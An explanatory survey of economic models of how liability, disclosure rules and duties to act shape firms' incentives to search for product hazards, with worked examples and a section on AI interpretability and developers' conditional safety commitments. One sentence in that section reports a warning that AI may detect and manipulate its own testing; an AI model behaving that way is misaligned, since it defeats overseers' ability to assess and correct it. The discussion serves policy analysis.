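# Economic Models of How Hard Firms Search for Hazards When Findings Create Liability or Duties

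## Why a firm might choose not to look for hazards

Firms usually know more than anyone else about the dangers of their products, and they can learn more by testing. But the results may cost them money. A drug company that runs a longer safety trial may find a side effect it must report, and a carmaker that re-tests an old model may find a defect it has to recall. Law and economics uses economic models to study how legal rules change behaviour. In its models of testing, a firm weighs these costs before choosing its search effort, which is how much it spends on finding out whether its product is hazardous, and sometimes it does best by not finding out. Economists use the term "strategic ignorance" for choosing not to learn something because knowing it would leave one worse off.

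The concern that firms may avoid looking for hazards predates the formal models. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, credit the legal scholar Anthony Kronman with an informal version from 1978, in which people gather more information when nobody can make them reveal it. In 1992 Steven Shavell, writing alone and with Louis Kaplow, examined the related question of whether liability for harm leads people to find out how dangerous their activities are. Developers of artificial intelligence now face the same choice about whether to look for hazards, since some have promised costly safeguards if they find that a system is dangerous.

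### When free information can hurt

A person who decides alone has no reason to turn down free information. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out a short proof that I. J. Good published in 1967 and that Frank Ramsey had sketched in unpublished notes in the 1920s. Suppose someone must choose among several acts and could first run a free test. Without the test, she picks the one act that does best on average across all the results the test might have given. With it, she picks the best act for each result separately. Write g(k, j) for the value of act j when the result is k, weighted by the probability of that result. The proof is then one line:

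Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j)

The left side is the value of testing first. It is at least as large as the right side, because the person who tests can ignore the result and do what she would have done anyway. It is strictly larger whenever some possible result would change her decision.

According to Skyrms, the proof requires that running the test not change the state of the world, and that the acts open to her afterwards be equivalent to those open to her before. He illustrates a failure with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure it is. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, reports the usual defence of Good's principle, that apparent exceptions all involve some hidden cost of learning. For a firm, the hidden cost comes mostly from other people.

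Better information can leave a firm worse off. In a standard example from game theory, described by Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, two manufacturers of the same good each choose how much to produce. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output, and production costs nothing. If the two choose at the same moment, each makes 4 units and earns 16. Now suppose one of them, the follower, sees the other's output before choosing her own. The leader knows she will see it, so he produces 6. Her best reply is 3, which earns her 9, or 7 less than before, while he earns 18. She would like to announce in advance that she will produce 4 whatever she sees, but nobody would believe her, because once the leader has produced 6, making 4 would earn her only 8. Bertschinger and colleagues also prove that, unless one restricts how the information may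 change, almost every game has some change that leaves a player better informed and worse off.

Testing a product can change how others treat the firm. A court may treat a known hazard as proof of carelessness, and it can compel testimony about what the firm knew. Regulators may order a recall. Customers who hear bad news buy less, and the firm may have publicly promised to stop selling if it found a certain kind of problem. In each case, once the firm knows about the hazard, carrying on as before becomes more expensive or impossible. Good's proof requires that the same acts remain open after the test, and that condition no longer holds.

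### The legal rules

Strict liability makes a firm pay for harm its product causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, the firm pays only if its care fell below a legal standard. Shavell (2008) notes in *Liability for Accidents* that negligence is the dominant rule and that strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

In the basic model, strict liability and negligence both lead the firm to take the right amount of care. Let x be spending on care, a(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm. The socially best level of spending, x\*, minimises x + a(x)h. Under strict liability the firm expects to pay x + a(x)h, so it chooses x\* too. Under negligence, suppose courts set the standard at x\*. A firm that meets the standard pays only x\*, while a firm that falls below it expects to pay x + a(x)h, which is at least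 x\* + a(x\*)h and therefore more than x\*, so the firm meets the standard.

This equivalence does not hold for kinds of care that a court cannot observe. A longer survey of the same title, Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005), shows that courts have to leave such care out of the negligence standard, so firms choose it badly under negligence but correctly under strict liability. Shavell gives research and development as an example of conduct that is hard to write into a standard. Search effort looks like another, because it is harder for a court to decide which experiments a manufacturer should have thought of running than to check whether a machine had a guard.

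Two other kinds of rule apply to what the firm has found, whether or not anyone has been hurt. Under mandatory disclosure, a firm must reveal whatever it has learned about its product's risk, while under voluntary disclosure it may stay silent. Polinsky and Shavell note, for instance, that the US Food and Drug Administration requires written reports of adverse experiences with a trial drug that are "both serious and unexpected". A duty to act requires the firm to repair the product, pause its sale or add safeguards once it has found a hazard. The finding that brings this duty into force is called its trigger.

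Regulators could in principle avoid this problem by ordering firms to search. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would do no damage if government could perfectly regulate the gathering of information. But regulators can only order tests they know enough to specify. US rules, for example, require bicycle manufacturers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but don't require them to test for a heavier one or check how long the brake cables last.

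### Interpretability and conditional commitments

Interpretability research studies an AI model's internal workings to learn what it represents and why it acts as it does. Researchers look for patterns in the model's internal activity that correspond to particular concepts or aims, then alter those patterns to see whether its behaviour changes. This is useful for safety work because watching behaviour may not be enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the AI developer's framework for catastrophic risk, warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. It lists alignment assessments that incorporate interpretability among the company's planned measures for its most capable systems. Spending on interpretability is thus partly search effort in the sense used here, because it might reveal a hazard that no ordinary test would show.

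Several AI developers have also committed themselves to act if they find certain hazards. Under the kind of commitment described in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a developer names a "tripwire" capability, such as expertise that would help someone build weapons of mass destruction, and promises specific safeguards if a model turns out to have it. By December 2025 twelve companies had published frontier safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that there were "distortive pressures" on the company's risk assessment, because declaring that a model had crossed certain lines would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down alone. He does not think the company made unreasonable judgments,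 and he credits the policy with defences against misuse that Anthropic would not otherwise have built. The current version commits Anthropic to delay only in situations defined by what its competitors are doing, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in others.

### A worked example

This section makes most of its argument through one example, with amounts in millions of dollars. A product has a hidden hazard with probability p = 0.1. A search costs the firm k = 5 and is certain to find the hazard if it exists. The remedy cost, which the firm pays to repair the hazard, is C = 200. An unrepaired hazard causes harm of H = 1,000, of which the firm expects to pay only L = 100, perhaps because nine in ten victims cannot trace their injury to its source. A clean result is a search that finds no hazard and that the firm can show to others. It is worth B to the firm in extra sales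 or cheaper insurance.

The example assumes that silence carries no penalty, which is a large simplification. Nobody suspects a firm that has nothing to show, and the firm pays the same L whether or not it knew about the hazard. In reality, customers may well draw conclusions from silence, and courts are often harder on a firm that knew. The example also assumes that the firm cares only about its average profit. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, study people who dislike risk. They find that when insurance is available, these people may prefer to insure without learning whether they are a good or a bad risk, because finding out is itself a gamble.

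Start with society. Without a search, expected harm is pH = 100. With a search followed by repair, the cost is 5 for certain and a one-in-ten chance of spending 200, which comes to 25. The gain is

p(H − C) − k = 0.1 × 800 − 5 = 75.

The social value of information is how much better off everyone affected expects to be if the firm investigates, before the cost of investigating. Here it is 80. (B is left out on the assumption that the firm wins it from rivals. If a clean result also helps customers choose, society gains more.)

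The private value of information is the same gain counted for the firm alone. Suppose first that there is no duty to act. Nine times in ten the search comes back clean and the firm collects B. The tenth time it finds the hazard, compares a repair bill of 200 with an expected payment of 100, and leaves the hazard where it is. It is no worse off than if it had never looked, so its net gain from searching is

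(1 − p)B − k = 0.9B − 5.

Under a duty to act, the firm has to repair what it finds. It saves L and spends C, and its net gain becomes

(1 − p)B + p(L − C) − k = 0.9B − 15.

| Value of a clean result (B) | Firm's net gain, no duty | Outcome | Firm's net gain, duty to act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.5 | No search | −10.5 | No search |
| 10 | +4 | Search, hazard stays | −6 | No search, hazard stays |
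| 20 | +13 | Search, hazard stays | +3 | Search and repair |

At B = 10, the duty lowers the private value of information from 9 to −1, before subtracting the cost of searching, so the firm would refuse to search even if searching were free. Without the duty, Good's theorem holds because the firm can always ignore bad news, but the duty removes that option.

The two formulas differ by p(C − L), or 10, which is the expected extra cost of repairs the firm would not have chosen to make. If a repair cost less than L, the firm would make it voluntarily, so the duty would neither change its conduct nor discourage search. A duty to act therefore changes conduct only where the firm would not otherwise repair, and there it also lowers the private value of searching. Someone who wants those repairs has to accept some loss of search or find another way to pay for searching.

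When B = 10, the duty stops the search, but the hazard would have stayed in the product anyway because the firm would not have acted on the finding. The duty makes the public less safe only if it deters searches that would have led to some voluntary repairs, which can easily happen when repair costs vary. Suppose the firm learns the cost of repair only after finding the hazard, and the cost is equally likely to be 50 or 350, so the average is still 200. Without a duty, the firm now repairs the hazard when the cost is 50, and at B = 10 its net gain from searching is 6.5. With the duty, its net gain is still −6, so it does not search. Society loses the cheaper repairs, which would have been worth 42.5 after paying for the search.

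Most firms can choose how hard to look as well as whether to look. Let s be the probability that an investigation reaches a definite answer, and let the investigation cost 5s², so that certainty still costs 5. A failed investigation gives the firm no information and no evidence to show others. (Tests that return a wrong answer need a richer model.) If V is the private value of a full search, the firm maximises sV − 5s², which gives s = V/10, limited to between 0 and 1. At B = 10, the duty to act lowers s from 0.9 to 0. At B = 20, it lowers s from 1 to 0.8, but the public is much safer because the firm now repairs every hazard it finds, whereas before it repaired none. The amount a firm tests is therefore a poor way to judge a duty to act.

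### Three responses

Some economists argue that firms should sometimes be free to keep quiet about what they find, because duties discourage search. In the base example with B = 10, removing the duty leads the firm to search again but not to make repairs. The argument therefore requires search to bring some other benefit, such as repairs cheap enough that the firm would make them without a duty, or good news that helps customers choose.

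Others would make the firm pay for the harm. If L rises from 100 to 1,000, the firm repairs the hazard without being required to, so the duty to act becomes redundant. The firm then gains 0.9B + 75 from searching, which is positive even if a clean result is worth nothing. This works only if the firm can afford the damages and the victims can prove their case.

The remaining proposal is to penalise firms that fail to look. At B = 10, with the duty in place, any penalty above 6 for not investigating makes searching cheaper than not searching, and the firm then repairs what it finds. But someone has to tell a serious investigation from a token one, and Shavell expects courts to find that kind of judgement difficult.

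All of these fit the same formula. Their supporters disagree mainly about how much of the harm firms actually pay for and whether an outsider can see how hard a firm has looked. They also disagree about the value of knowledge that does not lead to a repair.

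## The case that duties to disclose findings discourage testing

A duty to disclose is less demanding than the duty to act in the worked example, but customers who hear bad news may buy less. Several economists have argued that the prospect of lost sales alone can discourage firms from testing, and that customers may know more if firms are free to hide bad results.

### Free tests

Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, studied sellers who can test their product at no cost. They found that, because of what buyers infer from silence, such a seller fails to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory.

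Suppose a product is safe with probability 0.8. The seller earns 110 if buyers know it is safe, nothing if they know it is dangerous, and 100 if they know only this probability. Under mandatory disclosure, buyers infer from a seller's silence that it has not tested, so an untested product still earns 100. Testing would give the seller an 80% chance of earning 110 and a 20% chance of earning nothing, or 88 on average, so the seller declines the test even though it is free.

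The outcome changes if the seller may hide bad results. If buyers still took silence to mean that the seller had not tested, a seller that tested could charge 110 after a good result and 100 after a bad one, or 108 on average. Every seller would therefore test. Buyers expect this, so they take silence to mean a bad result and refuse to buy. The seller ends up testing and earning 88, which is 12 less than under mandatory disclosure. The duty to disclose helps the seller because it lets buyers believe that a silent seller has not tested.

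*Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) describes a similar predicament. A sender, such as a company trying to persuade customers, would like to commit to gathering no evidence. If it can gather evidence secretly and cheaply, it will do so anyway, and its audience benefits.

Economists call the process that leads buyers to take a seller's silence as a sign of poor quality "unraveling". Polinsky and Shavell discuss a version that Sanford Grossman published in 1981. Suppose all sellers know the quality of their goods and can prove it. If several stay silent, buyers value each of them at the average for the group. The best of the silent sellers is above that average, so it discloses its quality. The average among the rest falls, which gives the next best seller a reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst has nothing to gain. If markets always worked like this, buyers would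 learn nothing new from a duty to disclose, and the duty could only reduce testing.

The seller in the example turns down a free test because buyers think almost as well of an untested product as of one they know to be safe. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, give the exact condition. Let π(q) be the firm's profit when buyers believe that the product is good with probability q, and suppose a product they know to be bad earns nothing. A firm that must report every result will pay for a test, if the test is cheap enough, only when

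π(q) < q π(1).

In the example, π(0.8) is 100 and 0.8 × π(1) is 88, so the condition fails, but it may well hold for medicines. Dahm and colleagues cite an estimate that the most successful tenth of new drugs accounted for 52% of the value of all new drugs, which suggests that profits rise steeply with quality. A drug company would then have some reason to test even if it had to publish all its results.

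### When tests cost money

Most tests are expensive, and customers often can't tell whether a firm has run one. Polinsky and Shavell build their model around this. Many firms each make a different product, and no firm knows the average harm h that its product will cause. A firm can learn h by spending k, which varies across firms. The basic model has no liability, so customers bear the harm. They know how harm varies across products, but not whether a particular firm has tested. A firm that has tested can prove its result.

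Let π(h) now stand for the profit of a firm whose customers expect harm h. Customers pay less for a product they expect to do more harm, so π falls as h rises.

Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests earns π(h) for whatever h it finds. A firm that doesn't test has nothing to disclose. Its customers know this and expect average harm E(h), so it earns π(E(h)). The private value of information is the difference:

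E(π(h)) − π(E(h)).

In this model, a test always has positive value to the firm. After testing, the firm could sell the same quantity as before by lowering its price to match any harm above what was expected, or raising its price to match any harm below it. Its average price and profit would then be the same as without the test, and it can do better by also adjusting the quantity. So unlike the seller in the earlier example, the firm never refuses a free test, but it may refuse to pay for one that is worth its cost to society.

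Under voluntary disclosure, let e be the harm that customers expect from a silent firm. A firm that has tested reveals h if it is below e and otherwise keeps quiet and earns π(e). An untested firm also earns π(e), because customers can't tell the two apart. Testing therefore raises profit only when the news is good, and its private value is

∫₀ᵉ [π(h) − π(e)] f(h) dh,

where f(h) is the probability density of h.

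Customers arrive at e by asking who is likely to be silent. Let t be the share of firms that test and F(e) the chance that harm is below e. The silent firms are the 1 − t that never tested and the t(1 − F(e)) that tested and found harm of at least e. The untested make up a share u of all silent firms:

u = (1 − t) / [(1 − t) + t(1 − F(e))].

The harm that customers expect from a silent firm is then

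e = u E(h) + (1 − u) E(h | h ≥ e).

This definition is circular because e depends on the share of firms that test, which depends on the private value of information, which depends on e. Polinsky and Shavell prove that at least one value of e satisfies the definition. The right-hand side is higher than e when e equals average harm and lower than e when e equals the worst possible harm, so the two sides are equal at some value of e in between, possibly more than one.

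Silence doesn't unravel here because some silent firms don't know how harmful their products are. Those products are less harmful on average than e, so firms with bad results benefit from being mistaken for ignorant ones. Even the safest firm that is hiding a result, with harm slightly above e, would lose by revealing it.

Firms that have not tested would like to prove that they have nothing to hide. Polinsky and Shavell assume that no private auditor could certify this. They acknowledge some tension with their assumption that the state can find out what a firm knows when disclosure is mandatory, but reply that the state can issue subpoenas and compel testimony. Proof of ignorance would make a large difference. Dahm and colleagues, citing earlier work on clinical trials, report that a voluntary database of results leads to unraveling because a company without results can show that it has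 none.

### An example with numbers

Suppose customers will pay 10 − q for the qth unit of a harmless product, and production costs nothing. Harm per unit is 0 or 4 with equal chance. If customers expect harm e, they will pay 10 − q − e. The firm does best by selling (10 − e)/2 units at a price of (10 − e)/2, so its profit is

π(e) = (10 − e)²/4.

Now suppose half of all firms can test fairly cheaply, while the other half would have to pay 10, which is too much for testing to be worthwhile under either rule. If the first half test under voluntary disclosure, then out of every 100 firms, 25 announce that their product is harmless and 75 say nothing. Of the silent firms, 50 are untested, with average harm of 2, and 25 are hiding harm of 4. Customers therefore expect harm of (50 × 2 + 25 × 4)/75, or about 2.67, from a silent firm.

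| | Profit, mandatory disclosure | Profit, voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Tested, harm is 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Tested, harm is 4 | 9 | 13.4 |
| Average if tested | 17 | 19.2 |
| Untested | 16 | 13.4 |
| Private value of information | 1 | 5.8 |

Testing is worth almost six times as much to the firm when it may hide the results as when it must disclose them. Of the increase of 4.8, only 2.2 comes from being able to hide a bad result. The other 2.6 comes from the lower profit of firms that don't test, since customers suspect them of hiding something. Both effects hold generally in Polinsky and Shavell's model, so the private value of information is always higher under voluntary disclosure.

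### Whether the extra testing is worth having

Polinsky and Shavell measure the social value of information by assuming that customers buy a product whenever it is worth more to them than its production cost and harm combined. In the example, this value is 2, twice what testing is worth to a firm under mandatory disclosure. The ratio is the same for any straight-line demand curve because a monopolist captures only half of the possible gains from trade. Firms that must disclose therefore tend to test too little, and letting them withhold findings can offset this.

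Suppose every firm in the example could test at a cost of 1.2. Under mandatory disclosure none would, because testing is worth only 1 to them. Under voluntary disclosure all would, because testing is worth at least 4.5 to a firm however few others do it. Customers then infer that silent firms have harmful products, just as they do when tests are free, so they learn the truth about every product. They buy more of the harmless products and less of the harmful ones. This is worth 1.5 per firm (somewhat less than 2, because firms charge more than their costs), so society gains 0.3 per firm after paying for the test. This is the best case for letting firms keep quiet, since customers end up fully informed without any firm being forced to disclose.

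But the result depends on testing being cheap for nearly all firms. If testing costs half the firms 10, as in the earlier case, and the other half 1.2, the firms with the cheaper tests again test only under voluntary disclosure. Averaged over all firms, customers' better purchases are now worth only 0.5 per firm, because customers never hear the bad results and are too suspicious of untested products. The tests cost an average of 0.6 per firm, so society loses. If the cheaper tests cost less than 1, those firms would test under either rule, and mandatory disclosure would be better because customers would see every result.

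Voluntary disclosure can also cause too much testing. When half the firms test, a firm in the example would pay up to 5.8, largely to escape suspicion, for information that is never worth more than 2 to society. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, cite a similar 1994 result by Shavell that mandatory disclosure leads to the best outcome, and voluntary disclosure does not, when a buyer and a seller start out equally informed. They show that mandatory disclosure no longer leads to the best outcome if the seller knows more from the start, which they think is common.

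Even under mandatory disclosure, a firm can value information more than society does. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a product is worth 5 to nine-tenths of customers and 7 to the rest, and harm is 4 with probability 0.8 and 6 otherwise. Without a test, expected harm is 4.4, so the firm charges 0.6, sells to everyone and earns 0.6. With a test, it charges 1 in either case. Everyone buys if harm is 4, but only the keener customers buy if harm is 6, so average profit is 0.82. Information is therefore worth 0.22 to the firm but only 0.18 to society. The other 0.04 comes from the keener customers, who got a better deal when the firm didn't know how much it could charge them.

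Polinsky and Shavell use the same two kinds of customer to show that either disclosure rule can be better for welfare. Half the firms can test at a cost of 0.2 and half at a cost of 1. When harm is probably low, as above, the firms with the cheaper test run it under both rules, and welfare is 0.79 under mandatory disclosure and 0.70 under voluntary disclosure. If the chance of low harm falls to 0.25, testing is worth 0.175 to a firm that must disclose and 0.218 to one that needn't. The firms with the cheaper test then run it only under voluntary disclosure, and welfare is 0.163 under that rule and 0.15 under mandatory disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell say they could not find an appealing general description of the conditions that favour each rule.

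In this model, firms reveal only findings that are better than customers expected. The gain from extra testing comes from people who buy a safe product that they would otherwise have avoided. Firms keep the hazards they find secret, and the model doesn't include repairs. Polinsky and Shavell also consider customers who can protect themselves, for instance by taking a drug only with meals. Firms then have an extra reason to find and reveal risks, but they still hide the worst ones. So the model is a better argument for leaving firms free to advertise their safety record than for expecting them to uncover dangers.

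Firms that can choose what to publish may also choose less informative tests. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies sellers who choose their own test and whether to disclose the result. Simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate such a market, and a planner could improve it by raising the standard for a pass.

### Enforcement

Polinsky and Shavell compare a duty that every firm obeys with no duty at all, but in practice firms only partly comply with such duties. The US drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial linked long-term use to heart attacks and strokes. It later emerged that Merck had failed to warn of these dangers before the withdrawal. A 2007 US law requires companies to report basic trial results, with fines of up to $10,000 a day for failing to do so, but campaigners complain that the authorities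 rarely impose them.

Dahm and colleagues ask what happens when enforcement becomes stricter. In their model, an agency inspects the product of any firm that reports nothing. If the product is bad, the agency discovers this with probability ρ. It then also learns whether the firm knew, and if so it imposes a fine F. A firm with a bad result owns up if

(1 − ρ) π(silent) ≤ ρF,

where π(silent) is its profit when neither the firm nor the agency has reported anything. A large enough fine therefore always produces honesty. But it also makes testing less attractive, as the following numbers illustrate. Suppose the product is good with probability 0.5, a test gives a definite answer 80% of the time, and profit is 100 times the square of the probability that buyers attach to the product being good.

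| Chance of detection | Fine | Results the firm reports | Most it would pay for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Good only | 38.9 |
| 20% | 10 | Good only | 37.6 |
| 20% | 130 | All | 17.8 |
| 50% | 130 | All | 13.3 |

A 20% chance of detection and a fine of 10 make the firm no more honest than it would be with no enforcement, but they still discourage testing slightly. Raising the fine to 130 makes the firm honest but cuts the value of the test by more than half.

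More surprisingly, the value falls again when detection rises to 50%, even though an honest firm never pays a fine. Dahm and colleagues attribute this to what they call the confidence effect. Buyers trust an untested firm's product more after a thorough inspection finds nothing. Here the probability they assign to the product being good rises from 0.56 to 0.67, so the firm has more to lose by running its own test.

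Dahm and colleagues construct a case in which the best fine is lower than the maximum, an exception to the standard law enforcement advice to set the highest possible fine and save money on inspections. In their case, the same rules apply to several markets, and strict enforcement would stop all testing in one of them, where some selectively reported tests are better than none. In the examples they explored, however, enforcing disclosure was often an improvement.

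Penalties can also affect whether firms disclose what they know. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studies sellers who owe damages if they withhold an estimate of an asset's value. They disclose less often when damages rise or when courts are more likely to catch them, presumably because a buyer who expects compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller has said nothing. According to *Damages and Materiality* (2024), this result doesn't generally hold when managers receive information at random times and can build a reputation for candour.

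### Tests that the regulator cannot see

Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, replaces the customers in the earlier models with a regulator who decides whether a product stays on the market. Testing is free, and the company also wants to withdraw a product that is dangerous enough, perhaps because it fears lawsuits, but it tolerates more risk than the regulator does. Herresthal finds that the regulator is sometimes better off if it can't see the tests.

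For example, suppose a drug is safe with probability 0.8. The regulator wants it on the market only if that probability is at least 0.7, while the company would keep selling at anything above 0.4. The company can test for up to a year, and at some random moment the tests may show conclusively whether the drug is safe. Such a result arrives at a rate of two a year if the drug is safe and one a year if it is dangerous. Because conclusive results tend to come sooner for safe drugs, each month without one lowers the probability that the drug is safe. That probability falls to 0.7 after about six and a half months and to 0.6 by the end of the year.

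If the regulator sees every test, the company stops testing after six and a half months, having identified 42% of dangerous drugs. It stops then because, if it continued without a conclusive result, the regulator would withdraw a drug the company still wanted to sell.

If testing is hidden, the company tests for the whole year. It reports any proof of danger, because it doesn't want to sell such a drug either, and otherwise it says nothing. When the regulator hears nothing, it can leave the drug on the market, since the drug is then safe with a probability of about 0.92. The company now exposes 63% of dangerous drugs, and no safe drug leaves the market in either case, so both the company and the regulator are better off.

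The result reverses when the two are closer together. If the company would sell only above 0.55, say, it would test for the whole year even with the regulator watching, and secrecy would merely let it hide inconclusive results that the regulator would have acted on. The dividing line in this example is about 0.48. The regulator could do better than complete secrecy by looking at the results some of the time. With the first company, it does best by looking with a probability of about 0.49, which is just low enough to keep the company testing.

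Herresthal's argument assumes a company that would act on sufficiently bad news without being told to. A company that wanted to sell the drug whatever it found would gain nothing from secret tests, and the regulator would do equally well with or without secrecy. The model also has another equilibrium, in which the regulator treats silence as a reason to withdraw the drug and secrecy makes no difference to anyone.

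### Regulators who act on what firms find

When a regulator responds sensibly to evidence, firms may have no reason to produce it. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) studies a firm that can divert part of its development budget to looking for harm. Whatever the firm finds becomes public, and the more it diverts, the less likely it is to develop the product successfully. One of the paper's motivating cases is OpenAI, which promised a fifth of its computing resources to a team working on long-term risks, never delivered them, and then disbanded the team.

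The regulator in the model can investigate only once the product is on sale. It can ban the product, or allow it and fine the firm, but a fine requires proof of harm. Figueroa and colleagues identify the combinations of fines, banning powers and investigation budgets that lead the regulator to decide efficiently, and find that the firm does no searching under any of them.

When expected harm is moderate, the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, so a firm that reveals harm is only fined for it. When expected harm is large, the regulator bans such products. The firm could avoid a ban by showing how much harm its product does, but the fine would take all its profit. To get firms to search using only bans and fines, lawmakers would have to accept some bad decisions by the regulator, such as by letting it ban products without proof when expected harm is small or by limiting fines when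 expected harm is large.

Figueroa and colleagues mainly have in mind products that firms can't easily modify, such as asbestos and lead paint. Their result is less worrying for hazards that a firm could repair cheaply, because the firm itself would gain something by finding them early.

### When the firm pays for the harm

All these results depend on someone else bearing at least part of the harm. Polinsky and Shavell show that under strict liability it makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory or voluntary. Customers know that the firm will compensate them, so they have no reason to care how risky the product is, and the firm has no reason to hide it. If customers can take precautions, the firm even wants to publicise bad news. Precautions make the product less attractive, so the firm bears their cost as well as paying for any harm that remains. Under negligence, firms meet the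 standard of care and so pay nothing, which leaves them as tempted to hide results as they would be with no liability.

Strict liability removes only a firm's reason to hide bad news from customers. Competitors also hear the news, as Schulte and Friehe (2025) recognise in *Disclosure depends on who listens*. In *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, Kao and Cunningham (2026) attribute a 17% fall in medical-device innovation after a release of withheld reports mainly to what firms learned about competitors' products.

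Strict liability does not guarantee the right amount of testing either. In the example with harm of 0 or 4, the firm now treats harm as a production cost. Its profit is (10 − h)²/4, as it was under mandatory disclosure, so testing is again worth 1 to the firm and 2 to society. *Uncertain product risk, information acquisition, and product liability* (Friehe and Schulte, 2017) finds that a firm that pays for all the harm may even search too much when a regulator also has to approve the product.

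Testing has so little value in Polinsky and Shavell's version partly because the firm chooses its level of care before it learns how harmful the product is, so it can use the result only to set a better price. In Shavell's 1992 model of liability, by contrast, the firm can use what it learns to prevent the harm.

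## The case that liability for harm makes firms investigate

The usual proof that strict liability and negligence both lead to the right amount of care assumes that the firm knows how much harm it might do. *Optimal Liability when the Injurer's Information about the Victim's Loss is Imperfect* points out that this requires the injurer to know the victim's loss before deciding whether to act. Shavell (1992) studied a firm that starts out ignorant and has to pay to find out, in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. A firm that will pay for the whole harm gains exactly as much from learning about it as society does, so it searches when it should. Negligence can have the same effect only if courts define it in certain ways.

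### Why strict liability works

In Shavell's model, as Goeschl and Pfrommer (2015), in *Learning by Negligence*, describe it, a firm doesn't know whether its activity is risky and can find out at a fixed cost, for instance by running more laboratory tests. Let p be the chance that the product is hazardous, x spending on care, a(x) the chance that a hazardous product causes an accident, and h the harm. A firm that doesn't search has to choose one level of care for both cases. It does best with x₀, which minimises x + p a(x)h. A firm that searches spends nothing on a harmless product. On a hazardous one it spends x₁, which minimises x + a(x)h. Before the cost of searching, the information is therefore worth

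[x₀ + p a(x₀)h] − p[x₁ + a(x₁)h],

which is the same as

(1 − p)x₀ + p{[x₀ + a(x₀)h] − [x₁ + a(x₁)h]}.

The first term is the money the firm saves by not taking precautions for a harmless product. The second is the gain from choosing better precautions for a hazardous one. Neither can be negative, because x₁ is by definition the best level of care for a hazardous product.

These are all the costs to society, and a strictly liable firm bears them all. The private value of information therefore equals its social value, and the firm searches whenever that value exceeds the cost of searching. Shavell notes in his survey that strict liability is also easier for courts to apply, because they only have to observe the harm. Under negligence, they must also determine the best level of care and compare it with what the firm did.

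In the base example, a firm that pays for all the harm (L = H = 1,000) and gets nothing from a clean result (B = 0) gains 75 from searching, the same as society. If the firm can also choose how thoroughly to search, it chooses the level that is best for society, because its costs and benefits are the same as society's.

However, the firm acts on its own estimate of p, which may be wrong. In the base example, a search is worth its cost only if the firm thinks the chance of a hazard is more than 1 in 160. Ben-Shahar (1997), in *Causation and Forseeability*, reports the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's argument that threatening an injurer who puts the probability of harm at zero is pointless. Liability therefore works best on hazards that a firm already half suspects. A firm may still know that an activity carries many risks it can't name, as in Ben-Shahar's example of handing a loaded gun to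 a child. Liability can then discourage the activity itself.

### Four versions of negligence

Under negligence, the incentive to search depends on what the court takes the firm to have known. The base example distinguishes only some of the standards a court could apply, so a second example uses a search that is not worth its cost. Suppose the repair still costs 200 but prevents only 800 of the harm, and a search costs 70. Searching then costs society 70 plus a one-in-ten chance of 400 for the repair and the remaining harm, or 110 on average, compared with 100 for not searching.

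| Rule | Net gain from searching, base example | Net gain from searching, costly search and partial repair |
|---|---|---|
| Society's own gain | +75 | −10 |
| Strict liability | +75 | −10 |
| Negligence, covering both search and care | +75 | −70 |
| Negligence, judged by what the firm should have known | +75 | −70 |
| Negligence, judged by what the firm actually knew | −25 | −90 |
| Negligence, judged by the true risk | +75 | +10 |

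**Search and care.** A court can require the firm to make any worthwhile search and then take the right precautions. In the base example, a firm that skips the search is liable for any harm that follows. It would expect to pay 100, so it prefers to spend an average of 25 on the search and any repair. When the search costs 70, it isn't worthwhile, so the firm can skip it without being negligent and has no reason to search.

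Bajtelsmit and Thistle analyse a harsher version without that exemption, in which any firm that fails to inform itself is negligent. In the example with the costly search, the firm would then expect to pay 100 if it didn't search and 90 if it did, so it would search even though society would be better off if it didn't.

**What the firm should have known.** A court can get the same result by looking only at the firm's precautions. It requires the level of care the firm would have taken if it had gathered all the information worth gathering. In the base example, a firm that never looked is negligent because a worthwhile search would have led it to make the repair. Ben-Shahar describes a similar idea as "expensive foreseeability", under which courts excuse only risks that would have cost too much to anticipate.

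Ben-Shahar illustrates the limit with an American case from 1928. A railway employee negligently caused a parcel to fall from a train. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and the panicking crowd knocked over some scales that injured a passenger on another platform. The employees hadn't known what was in the parcel, and the court held that the harm was unforeseeable. Ben-Shahar writes that making the railway pay would either have changed nothing or led railways to spend too much on identifying freak accidents.

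Both of these standards give the right incentives, but courts need a lot of information to apply them. After an accident, they have to work out what a search would have cost and how likely it was to find anything.

Judging a firm only by what it knew at the time discourages it from searching, though the rule may seem fairer. In the base example, an ignorant firm could make the repair without checking whether the product needs it, but this would cost 200 to prevent expected harm of 100. A reasonable firm with no further information wouldn't do so, so the ignorant firm isn't negligent and pays nothing. If it searches, it spends 5 and then has to repair any hazard it finds, which costs another 20 on average. Searching is worth −25 to the firm and +75 to society, and the firm would refuse to search even if searching were free.

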